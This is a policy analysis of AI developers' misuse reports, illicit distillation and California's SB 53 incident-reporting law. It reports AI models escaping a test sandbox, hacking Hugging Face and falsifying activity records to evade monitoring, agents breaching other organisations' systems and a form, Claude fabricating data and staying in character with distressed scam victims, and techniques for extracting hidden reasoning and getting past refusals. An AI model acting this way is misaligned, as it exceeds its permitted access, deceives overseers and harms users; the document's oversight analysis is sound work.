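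Security researchers objected that the 13-page report contained no indicators of compromise. One consultant quoted by The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said much the same and added that the attackers had used off-the-shelf techniques. CyberScoop reports that he also criticised the report for offering little that outsiders could validate, but that other specialists thought it confirmed existing fears about AI-enabled hacking.

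Without the missing indicators, outsiders had little to compare against their own evidence and had to take the attribution and the degree of automation largely on trust. The automation figure also depends on what one counts. If people type ten of an attack's 100 commands, AI has done 90 percent of the work as measured by commands, but people may still have made every decision about whom to attack and what to steal.

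Some critics also doubted that AI agents could carry out such attacks without constant human help. Later findings have seriously weakened that objection. Anthropic has since found the same method in use among every class of attacker it investigated, and Google's analysts believe they have found an intrusion that AI ran without human involvement. The objection about missing evidence still stands, because evidence of later attacks doesn't show what happened in an earlier one.

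The case is mixed evidence that Anthropic wanted to help defenders. It published about two months after it detected the campaign. By then it had notified affected organisations and the authorities, who may have received details that the public did not. Other defenders learned what kind of attack to expect, but not how to find this one. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic included indicators with some of its cases. For a network of fake dating apps, it published web domains, an internet address and app package names, and privately gave Apple and Google further details. This was an improvement for defenders, whether or not the earlier criticism prompted it.

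The November report contained some marketing. Anthropic wrote that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it crucial for defence, and that its investigators had relied on Claude to analyse the case. But it also disclosed that Claude had often overstated its findings to the attackers and sometimes made up data, which an advertisement would have left out. Soon after publication, Anthropic corrected an exaggerated figure for the speed of the attack.

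*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, defends AI developers' threat-intelligence reports but also calls them marketing. It argues that distrust holds back corporate purchases of AI, so developers want to show that they can detect and stop abuse. It also warns that security teams that dismiss the reports will miss evidence only AI providers can supply. Both points are convincing. A true and useful warning can also help sell a product, as Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview later showed.

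Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded to the report by calling for urgent regulation of AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*, LeCun accused these people of using dubious studies so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence". Meta also had a stake in the dispute, because it had released many models that anyone could download.

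Anthropic's lobbying gives the accusation some support. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, which is evidence against the idea that it published to forestall regulation and is consistent with wanting rules that rivals would find harder to meet. But Newsom had signed the bill before the report came out. The case was also awkward evidence for restricting open models, because the attackers used Anthropic's own closed model. A supporter of restrictions could answer that if attackers can misuse a model its developer monitors, they can misuse an unmonitored one more easily. The report would support that argument, but that does not show that Anthropic published it for that purpose.

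Congress took up the case quickly. On November 26 the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Logan Graham, who led the company's team for testing models' dangerous capabilities, appeared at a hearing on December 17. The report had made Anthropic an expert witness on a threat that few others could observe, which helps any company with views on legislation. The hearing also helped legislators, who could question a witness in public about claims that readers of the report could not check.

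### Distillation and chip exports

When a company distils a competitor's model without permission, the main victim is the developer of the original model, so reports about distillation are a good place to look for commercial motives. They also bear on a long dispute over how far the United States should restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026 the US government opened the way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers.

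The three developers disclosed the problem in different ways. On February 12, 2026, Google described attempts by researchers and private companies "globally" to copy Gemini's abilities, including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. It named no company or country and requested no change in policy. Google called the practice intellectual property theft but said it did not typically endanger ordinary users. The same day, OpenAI sent the House committee on competition with China a memo accusing DeepSeek of using distillation to benefit from American developers' work.

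Later that month Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It argued that the findings strengthened the case for chip controls, because distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. It also warned that officials who did not know about distillation might take Chinese companies' rapid progress as proof that the controls had failed.

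By September, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It gave counts for five of them, over periods of different lengths. Dividing each count by the number of days makes them easier to compare:

| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
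| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average is more than three times Moonshot's. Even the averages may not be comparable, because Anthropic may have measured the shorter campaigns only at their busiest. The totals are much larger than in February, which could reflect more distillation, better detection or both.

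Anthropic accused Alibaba of making Claude write out its reasoning and training its Qwen models on the results. It said Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and its customers believed the answers came from its Kimi model. Some of the requests contained sensitive information, including working passwords for a Russian government database.

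These accusations rest largely on account records and traffic that only Anthropic can inspect. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that a US intelligence advisory also named six Chinese firms, and that Beijing rejected its claims. The advisory independently supports Anthropic's accusations only if the agencies had their own evidence and weren't just relying on what American developers had told them.

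Anthropic presented distillation as a danger to the public as well as to itself. It argued that a copied model does not inherit the original's safeguards and that the campaigns had exposed the personal data of hundreds of users. Google had seen little risk to ordinary users, but the two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because Google did not describe any company relaying its customers' requests. Anthropic's broader account of the harm would also be more likely to persuade a government to intervene in what might otherwise look like a dispute between competitors.

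The best explanation for OpenAI's memo and Anthropic's February disclosure is that the companies were inviting laws that would burden their rivals. Both named Chinese rivals and took their complaint to policymakers or tied it to export policy. This explanation fits Google's report poorly. It fits Anthropic's September account only partly, because Anthropic named even more rivals there but did not mention chip controls or ask for any law. That omission is weak evidence that Anthropic's aims had changed, since a company does not have to repeat a request that officials already know about.

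The findings do not clearly favour tighter chip controls. Anthropic wrote that illicit distillation lets a company acquire capabilities with a fraction of the computing power it would otherwise need. If so, restricting chips alone would hold such a company back less than officials might expect, and officials would also need to prevent unauthorised access to American models. But if Chinese companies depend heavily on copying, their progress is weak evidence of what they could achieve without it. To choose between these arguments, officials would need to know how much distillation improved the Chinese models, and the number of exchanges does not measure that.

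The September report also contained material useful to other developers and material flattering to Anthropic. The company described how attackers had recovered Claude's hidden reasoning by saving a coded reference to it and replaying the reference in a new session. It also reported that Zhipu had given up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to another American company's leading model because that model's safeguards seemed weaker. But Anthropic acknowledged that Zhipu had switched to Claude Opus 4.6 for the same reason.

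### OpenAI asks for a stronger SB 53

On August 21, 2026, exactly two years after its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It had not supported that law until Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. About a month before the request, two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

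OpenAI wanted developers to be required to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could both bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's post, which also called for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Disclosure would let outsiders learn of incidents that monitoring alone would reveal only to the developer.

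*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. He argued that new monitoring requirements could create a "moat" around established developers because newer companies would struggle to pay for the necessary staff and technology. OpenAI had similarly warned in its 2025 letter that early-stage companies often could not absorb the costs of regulation. Kimura added that the protections might still be necessary.

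The rules would protect OpenAI from less competition than this suggests. SB 53's main duties apply to large developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, so most start-ups would be exempt unless California lowered the threshold. OpenAI's largest competitors would have to comply but could afford to. A more plausible commercial benefit is that rivals would have to match spending OpenAI had already begun. The company said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In Denicolò's model of overcompliance, a firm adopts a standard early to persuade the government that compliance is cheap, whereas OpenAI was telling California that the safeguards were expensive and that everyone should have them.

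A desire to prevent legislation is a weaker explanation here. A company with that aim would have argued that its new controls made legislation unnecessary. OpenAI's narrow definition of an incident could have been an attempt to head off a broader rule. But the company had already backed laws in New York and Illinois with stronger requirements than SB 53, and Lehane was calling for a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development.

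Others explain the requests as marketing. The Next Web cites a Business Insider journalist's objection that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. But asking for a law adds little to such an advertisement, and it reminds customers that the company lost control of its models.

The July incident may explain the request better than any of the four motives. It accounts for the timing, and OpenAI asked for monitoring of the same kind of failure it had just suffered. OpenAI later wrote of a "closing window to establish durable safeguards" before AI outpaced the institutions governing it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the incident changed the company's mind or made its old position too embarrassing to defend. Brundage wrote that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race while fighting sensible rules, and pointed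 out that some of those now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

OpenAI made its request near the end of California's legislative session. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that on September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024. OpenAI's proposed monitoring would apply to a model's behaviour during training and testing. It would not require developers to look for misuse by customers after release, or to publish what they found.

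## What an outsider can infer from a report

As long as developers decide what to publish about misuse by their customers, officials need to know which conclusions the published reports can support. Six that a reader might draw are ranked here from best to worst supported:

| Conclusion | Support from the reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| This misuse happened | Strong | Outside access to account records |
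| AI gave real uplift | Moderate for speed and volume, weak for harm | The same attacker without the model |
| Misuse is growing | Moderate for new methods, weak for numbers | Counts made the same way each time |
| The developer's safeguards work | Weak | Misuse that nobody noticed |
| Misuse is common | Weak | A denominator |
| One developer is safer than another | Very weak | A common measure |

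### How far a report should move a belief

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To update on the evidence, a reader multiplies their earlier odds on the claim by this ratio.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that a developer has strong safeguards. Suppose also that developers with strong safeguards publish a detailed threat report with probability 0.6, and those with weak safeguards with probability 0.4. If the developer publishes a detailed report, the official should multiply the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, which raises them to 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent. If the developer doesn't publish one, the official should multiply the odds by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, which lowers the probability to 40 percent.

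Suppose independent testers stage misuse on the developer's models and the developer catches most of it. If that result is six times as likely with strong safeguards as with weak ones, it raises the official's confidence that the safeguards are strong from 50 percent to about 86 percent. A sceptic who started at 10 percent would reach 14 percent after the report alone and 40 percent after the test alone.

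An official who has both the report and the test can multiply their ratios only if the two are independent. The product is then 9, which gives a belief of 90 percent. If the testers had merely repeated the developer's report, their ratio would be 1 and the official's belief should stay at 60 percent.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often careful and careless developers publish. The same report has a different ratio for each claim. A developer would rarely invent a detailed criminal case, so the report strongly supports the claim that the case happened. But a developer with poor monitoring could easily publish such a case too, so the report hardly supports the claim that the developer monitors well.

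### Checking that a case is real

The best confirmation of a report comes from someone with separate access to the facts. In June 2025, Google found the Russian state hacking group APT28 using malware against Ukraine that queried a language model for commands while running. Google called it PROMPTSTEAL, and CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported the same malware as LAMEHUG. An official can therefore be confident that the malware existed. But it used Qwen, Alibaba's openly available model, so the case provides no evidence about the safeguards on Google's Gemini.

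Journalists can also provide supporting evidence, sometimes years before a report appears. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was being used to build a system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf, and linked the account to a surveillance vendor called S2T. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described an S2T brochure, found among leaked Colombian military files, that advertised very similar capabilities. The brochure makes it more likely that S2T sells such a product. It is weaker evidence that the banned account belonged to S2T, and it does not show that anyone used the new system against real people, which Anthropic also found no evidence of.

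Two developers may see the same actor. After OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender on its platform, Anthropic found a user in Kenya who was producing political posts in batches of 50 and telling Claude to make them look spontaneous. If each company identified the user from its own records, a mistake by one is unlikely to explain both findings. In the Central African Republic, a tip from the All Eyes on Wagner project led Anthropic to a Russian-run operation at a radio station. The project also used evidence from outside Claude to confirm the identities of the people involved.

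These accounts of outside confirmation come from Anthropic, so a careful official would also ask the other organisations what they saw and when. Their answers would matter most for distillation. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, the US advisory accusing Chinese AI companies of distillation came from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, but these count as three confirmations only if each agency had its own evidence.

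Technical indicators let readers check some of a report's claims themselves. Anthropic published a sample of about 70 fake news sites that it traced to a French advertising agency, along with an identifier showing that the sites ran on one shared system. On one day in September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. An outsider can use such details to confirm that the sites belonged together, but not that Claude wrote the articles. Anthropic also says that a post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa matched Claude's output exactly. Outsiders can read the post but can't check the match, because only Anthropic has the output.

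Embarrassing admissions also deserve extra weight, because a company has little reason to make them up. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards had let through many requests from two Iranian units building surveillance software. It also disclosed that Claude, while playing invented people on fake dating apps, stayed in character even in some conversations where its reasoning had identified the harm. Some users had described serious illness or acute distress. Google reported that Gemini declined to help a hacker with links to China, then gave useful information when the hacker claimed to be competing in a security competition.

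Some admissions are less damaging to a developer than they seem. A developer that admits its model helped someone design a weapon is also telling customers that the model is good at engineering. The dating-app admission is more convincing because it wouldn't impress any customer.

### How common misuse is and whether it is growing

A published case gives a minimum for how many people a kind of misuse has reached. Anthropic found that the dating apps had used more than 4,700 invented people to talk with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. If that finding is right, AI-run romantic deception has reached tens of thousands of people. That may be enough for a legislator deciding whether the problem is large enough to deserve attention, but it doesn't show whether the problem affects one dating-app user in ten or one in ten thousand.

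Anthropic came closer to a systematic count in biology. It examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harmful as well as beneficial use. This count is more informative than a selection of striking cases because it covers a fixed period and includes harmless projects. It would be more informative still if Anthropic had said how many efforts had potential for harmful use, or how many institutions it could not identify because they had hidden their location.

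Neutral figures from other sources do not fill the gap. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), Happe, Cito and Wachter note that even basic statistics on who uses which language model are scarce. One source they cite, the routing service OpenRouter, leaves out everyone who accesses a model directly through its developer.

Reports give better evidence about new methods than about rising numbers of attacks. Anthropic's finding that autonomous attacks had spread to every class of attacker it investigated could partly reflect a better search, but evidence from outside the threat reports supports it. According to Happe and colleagues, cochise, a research tool for automated hacking, became 16 to 25 times as successful with the models released around November 2025. They also describe JadePuffer, reported in July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation that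 a language model performed entirely. Attackers could hardly have relied on autonomous attacks before models were capable of them, so the spread is probably real.

A new category in a report doesn't necessarily mean that the activity is growing, because investigators may only just have started looking for it. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic described six cases involving conventional weapons, a category it said it had identified since its previous report. An official could learn more by asking when the company began looking for such cases and whether it had searched its older records.

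### How much the model added

Uplift is harder to establish than misuse because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a propagandist can write 100 posts a day alone, 900 with a freely available model and 1,000 with Claude. AI has added 900 posts a day, but Claude has added only 100 more than the free model would have. A legislator deciding whether AI makes propaganda worse needs the larger figure, while a regulator deciding whether stricter rules for Anthropic would help needs the smaller one.

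The evidence for faster and larger operations is fairly good. Happe and colleagues reviewed misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concluded that attackers mostly use language models to speed up their work, and rarely for novel attacks. Their review covers only cases the companies chose to report. But if a company favors novel cases, its reports should, if anything, make novel attacks look more common than they are, so the finding that they are rare is more credible. Anthropic likewise wrote that none of its September cyber cases depended on an entirely new technique.

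The most persuasive cases also show what the attacker could not do alone. One operator in Anthropic's report knew no Arabic but used Claude to hold recruitment conversations in Syrian dialect over several days and to translate replies as they arrived. Claude supplied a skill the operator lacked, though a hired interpreter or another model might have supplied it too. An interpreter would have cost more and could have told others about the operation.

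An operation can produce a lot of output and still do little harm. The French agency's network published thousands of articles in about 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, and its test flight appears to have failed. Google found malware called PROMPTFLUX that used Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus programs would not detect it, but judged that the version it saw could not compromise a victim's device. These assessments are believable partly because a company that wanted to exaggerate the danger would have left them out. But they could also serve a company that wants to play down its own responsibility.

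A controlled trial would provide the missing comparison by giving some participants the model and others only ordinary tools. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers and found that none had run such a trial on the flagship model it assessed. A trial would measure what the model can add for typical participants, and a misuse report could then show whether real attackers use it that way.

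### The clean record of Fable and Mythos

According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, only one of the misuse cases, an instance of illicit distillation, involved the company's strongest models (Fable or Mythos-class). The others involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This seems to be evidence that the safeguards on the strongest models work.

A report with no cases involving the strongest models is more surprising the more people used those models. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer publishes 30 cases and its strongest models account for 5 percent of use. (Anthropic's report describes somewhat more than 30 cases outside distillation, depending on how they are counted.) If the extra safeguards achieved nothing and people misused the strongest models at the same rate as the others, the expected number of cases involving them would be 30 × 0.05 = 1.5, and the probability of seeing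 none would be about e^−1.5, or 22 percent.

Now compare this with safeguards that prevent 80 percent of misuse. The expected number of cases falls to 0.3, and the probability of seeing none rises to 74 percent. The likelihood ratio is 74 ÷ 22, or about 3.3. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of use, for a reader who starts with a 50 percent belief that the safeguards are this good and otherwise thinks they achieve nothing:

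| Assumed share of use | Chance of no cases if safeguards achieve nothing | Chance of no cases if they prevent 80% of misuse | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 55% | 11 | 92% |
| 5% | 22% | 74% | 3.3 | 77% |
| 1% | 74% | 94% | 1.3 | 56% |

Anthropic did not publish the real share, but there are reasons to think it was small. Mythos models were not available to the public. Fable 5 was not generally released until June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days on national security grounds. The report covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, so ordinary customers could not have misused either model for at least six of those nine months.

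Restricting access is itself a safeguard, and there is evidence that it worked in at least one case. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model before its release, and Anthropic says all of them failed. But these failed attempts are poor evidence of what would happen once the model was generally available.

Other considerations give the clean record more weight. Anthropic wanted to publish novel cases, and serious misuse of Fable would have been one, so the report would probably have included any that investigators found. Anthropic also writes in the section on cyber operations that "no malicious activity was found" on Fable or Mythos. If that statement covers every cyber investigation and not just the published ones, the sample is much larger than 30, but the wording is unclear. Either way, the statement doesn't rule out misuse that Anthropic failed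 to detect.

Misuse can also move to weaker models. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's report worked entirely with two of its weakest models, because classifiers blocked the same requests on stronger ones. Anthropic judged that this had substantially limited the help the researcher received, which is reasonable evidence that the safeguards did some good. The covert platform for virologists sent more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. Claude had written much of the code that did this, after the developer presented it as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. In both cases the research continued without showing up as misuse of the stronger model.

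A high rate of blocked requests can be misleading. One AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract its hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, but even a 99 percent failure rate would have left about 120 techniques that worked. The company then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had succeeded.

### Whether publishing predicts conduct

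A reader who cannot judge a company's safeguards directly might hope that companies that disclose more also behave better. Some evidence of past behavior comes from the voluntary commitments that leading developers made to the White House from 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on them. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83.3 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. On protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

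These scores do not mean that companies broke nearly half of their promises, because Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company would score 53 percent if it kept 80 percent of its commitments and documented two thirds of those, or if it kept 53 percent and documented them all. The low score for model weights could reflect poor security or a sensible reluctance to describe it. The study is better evidence that governments could not tell whether companies had kept their promises.

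The Future of Life Institute's index assesses conduct more directly, though the institute also relies mainly on public information and cannot verify companies' claims. A panel of seven experts graded evidence collected up to June 3, 2026, on a scale where an A is worth 4. Anthropic (2.66), OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), the three developers that publish threat reports as a series, scored highest. The other six averaged 0.75. If publishing were unrelated to the scores, the chance of those three taking the top three places, in any order, would be 1 in 84.

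Some of this relationship is circular, because the index counts misuse reports in a company's favour. It also gives credit for answering the institute's own survey and endorsing its call for a ban on superintelligence. The index's Current Harms section is a fairer test because it concentrates on benchmark results and real incidents, and the gap there is much smaller. Anthropic received a B−, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Z.ai and Alibaba, for which the index lists no public misuse reports, each received a C−. xAI and Mistral, which also had none, failed. Publishing is therefore some evidence of which companies are likely to be careful, but much weaker evidence than the overall scores suggest.

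Companies that publish a great deal can still avoid commitments. The Future of Life Institute lists nine OpenAI misuse reports between February 2024 and February 2026, but OpenAI told its survey that it had no written requirement to notify any external body of a serious incident. Anthropic, the highest scorer, had weakened its earlier promise to pause development if its models became too dangerous. The institute concluded that leaders' reassuring statements at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differed so much from the companies' commercial and political conduct that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

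A threat report is better evidence than a promise because it describes something the company has already done. But threat reports can't be used to rank the companies that publish them. Anthropic's September report contains dozens of cases, while OpenAI's two most recent reports contain three between them. Anthropic could have more misuse, better investigators or a habit of saving cases for one long report. Even the index, which has a full page of evidence on incident reporting, lists Google's first misuse report, from January 2025, but omits the trackers that followed. An official would have to give all three companies the same test to learn which best controls misuse.

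## Reporting duties now in force and what they missed

California and the European Union already require some AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, and laws in New York and Illinois will do the same from the start of 2027. Officials may not learn from these reports what the voluntary threat-intelligence reports leave out, because legislators wrote the American laws mainly with disasters in mind, while threat-intelligence reports mostly describe misuse that a developer stopped before it became a disaster.

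### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face a fine under the law for failing to do so.

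The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

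A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack, or a crime such as extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

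The definition contains a rough test of uplift. It excludes the risk from information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. So a developer could not excuse its model's help with a weapon by pointing out that a rival's chatbot would have given the same help.

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred, so SB 53 does not oblige a developer to alert the police when it finds a customer planning an attack that has not yet hurt anyone, though other laws might.

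The report need only give the date, a short description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The statute does not require the report to state how long the problem lasted before the developer noticed it, or how many similar events fell just below the threshold.

Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also accepts them from the public through a confidential online portal. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office or the Attorney General may pass them to legislators, the governor, federal agencies or other state agencies. CalMatters (2025) notes that officials may first redact what companies call trade secrets.

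From 2027 the office must also send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, combined summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. Few companies train models this large, so legislators could learn that one of them had a serious incident without learning which. If no incident meets the definition, the summary will be almost empty.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The same penalty applies to a large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. This could cover some claims in threat reports. Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models is slightly more credible if a false statement could bring a fine. But the law protects good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, so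 an honest company can still be wrong about misuse it failed to detect.

### Which published cases would qualify

Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the fourth concerns a model that deceives its own developer. A developer that stops a customer's misuse before anyone is hurt therefore has nothing to report, however dangerous the customer's plan was. Applying the definitions to the main types of published case gives these results:

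| Published case | Reportable under SB 53? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Covert propaganda, such as the Burke Institute | No | Propaganda is not one of the listed kinds of conduct |
| Surveillance software for a state agency | No | Surveillance is not listed either |
| Romance scams and fake dating apps | No | Known losses are far below $1 billion |
| The espionage campaign of November 2025 | No | No known deaths, injuries or billion-dollar damage |
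| Google's fully automated intrusion | Only if the damage was catastrophic | The conduct may fit, but the harm must also be large enough |
| Risky research on viruses | No | No known harm resulted |
| Guidance software for a rocket | No | The weapons provision does not cover conventional weapons |
| Illicit distillation | No | Copying a model's answers does not expose its weights, and no known injury resulted |

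The $1 billion financial threshold excludes almost all ordinary crime. A scam network that took $10,000 a day would need about 274 years to reach it, and its many thefts might not count as a single incident. Forty separate AI-run attacks that each did $30 million of damage would total $1.2 billion, but none would qualify.

The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident, and it may never learn that an operation that used its model killed someone or did enormous damage. If it bans an account and investigates no further, the 15-day period may never begin.

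A regulator cannot use SB 53 to check whether a developer's threat reports are representative, because the law and the reports cover almost entirely different events. This does not make the law badly drafted, since a state office that received a report of every scam and fake news site would have trouble finding the few that needed urgent attention.

### An incident below the threshold

OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without any customer having misused them, so the case would not belong in a threat-intelligence report. However, many people had wanted a reporting law for this sort of event.

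Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an automated attacker had breached its systems, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role some days later. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to the test. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities.

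On August 10 a committee of the California State Assembly held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

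Only the fourth kind of critical safety incident could plausibly have covered the attack. The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so the exclusion doesn't apply, although KQED describes the law as expressly excluding OpenAI's kind of evaluation. Outside investigators found that the models had falsified some records of their activity, which looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring.

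The question would then be whether this demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the statute does not explain. Snow's answer is defensible because the models were trying to steal the answers to a test and physically injured nobody, but another official could reasonably have decided the opposite. The developer normally makes this judgement first, and if it decides an event does not qualify, the state may never hear of it.

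Most of the public evidence came from OpenAI and two research organisations it allowed to investigate, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI limited their investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could therefore explain much of what the models did, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation, and members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI with little success.

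Other incidents fell outside SB 53, including some in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The companies chose when to disclose them, and the delays varied widely. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

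Anthropic reported one of its own cases to the US government. A model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form found the real one online and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The State Department processed none of them. The episode did far less damage than SB 53 requires before a developer must report, but it revealed a weakness in how Anthropic had set up its tests.

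### California's response

SB 53's supporters wanted it to give officials better evidence about AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as letting companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. By that standard, the July incident was a missed opportunity, because legislators got the evidence from the press and the companies rather than through the law. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

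State Senator Scott Wiener said that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He wrote both that bill and SB 53 and was running for Congress at the time, so he had reasons to defend SB 1047, the stronger of the two. A spokeswoman for Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

The statute requires the Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not require the same review of the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the July attack from the reporting duty.

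Newsom asked for that review separately in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on September 18, four weeks after OpenAI had called for a stronger SB 53. The order gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to send him recommended changes to the state's AI safety laws. One possible change was a definition of critical safety incidents that covered "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent ones. Others were independent verifiers stationed inside AI companies and independent checks on the safety documents that developers must file.

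The recommendations became public on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state, and state power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. None of this is law yet, and until the legislature amends SB 53, developers can apply the definition that excluded the July attack.

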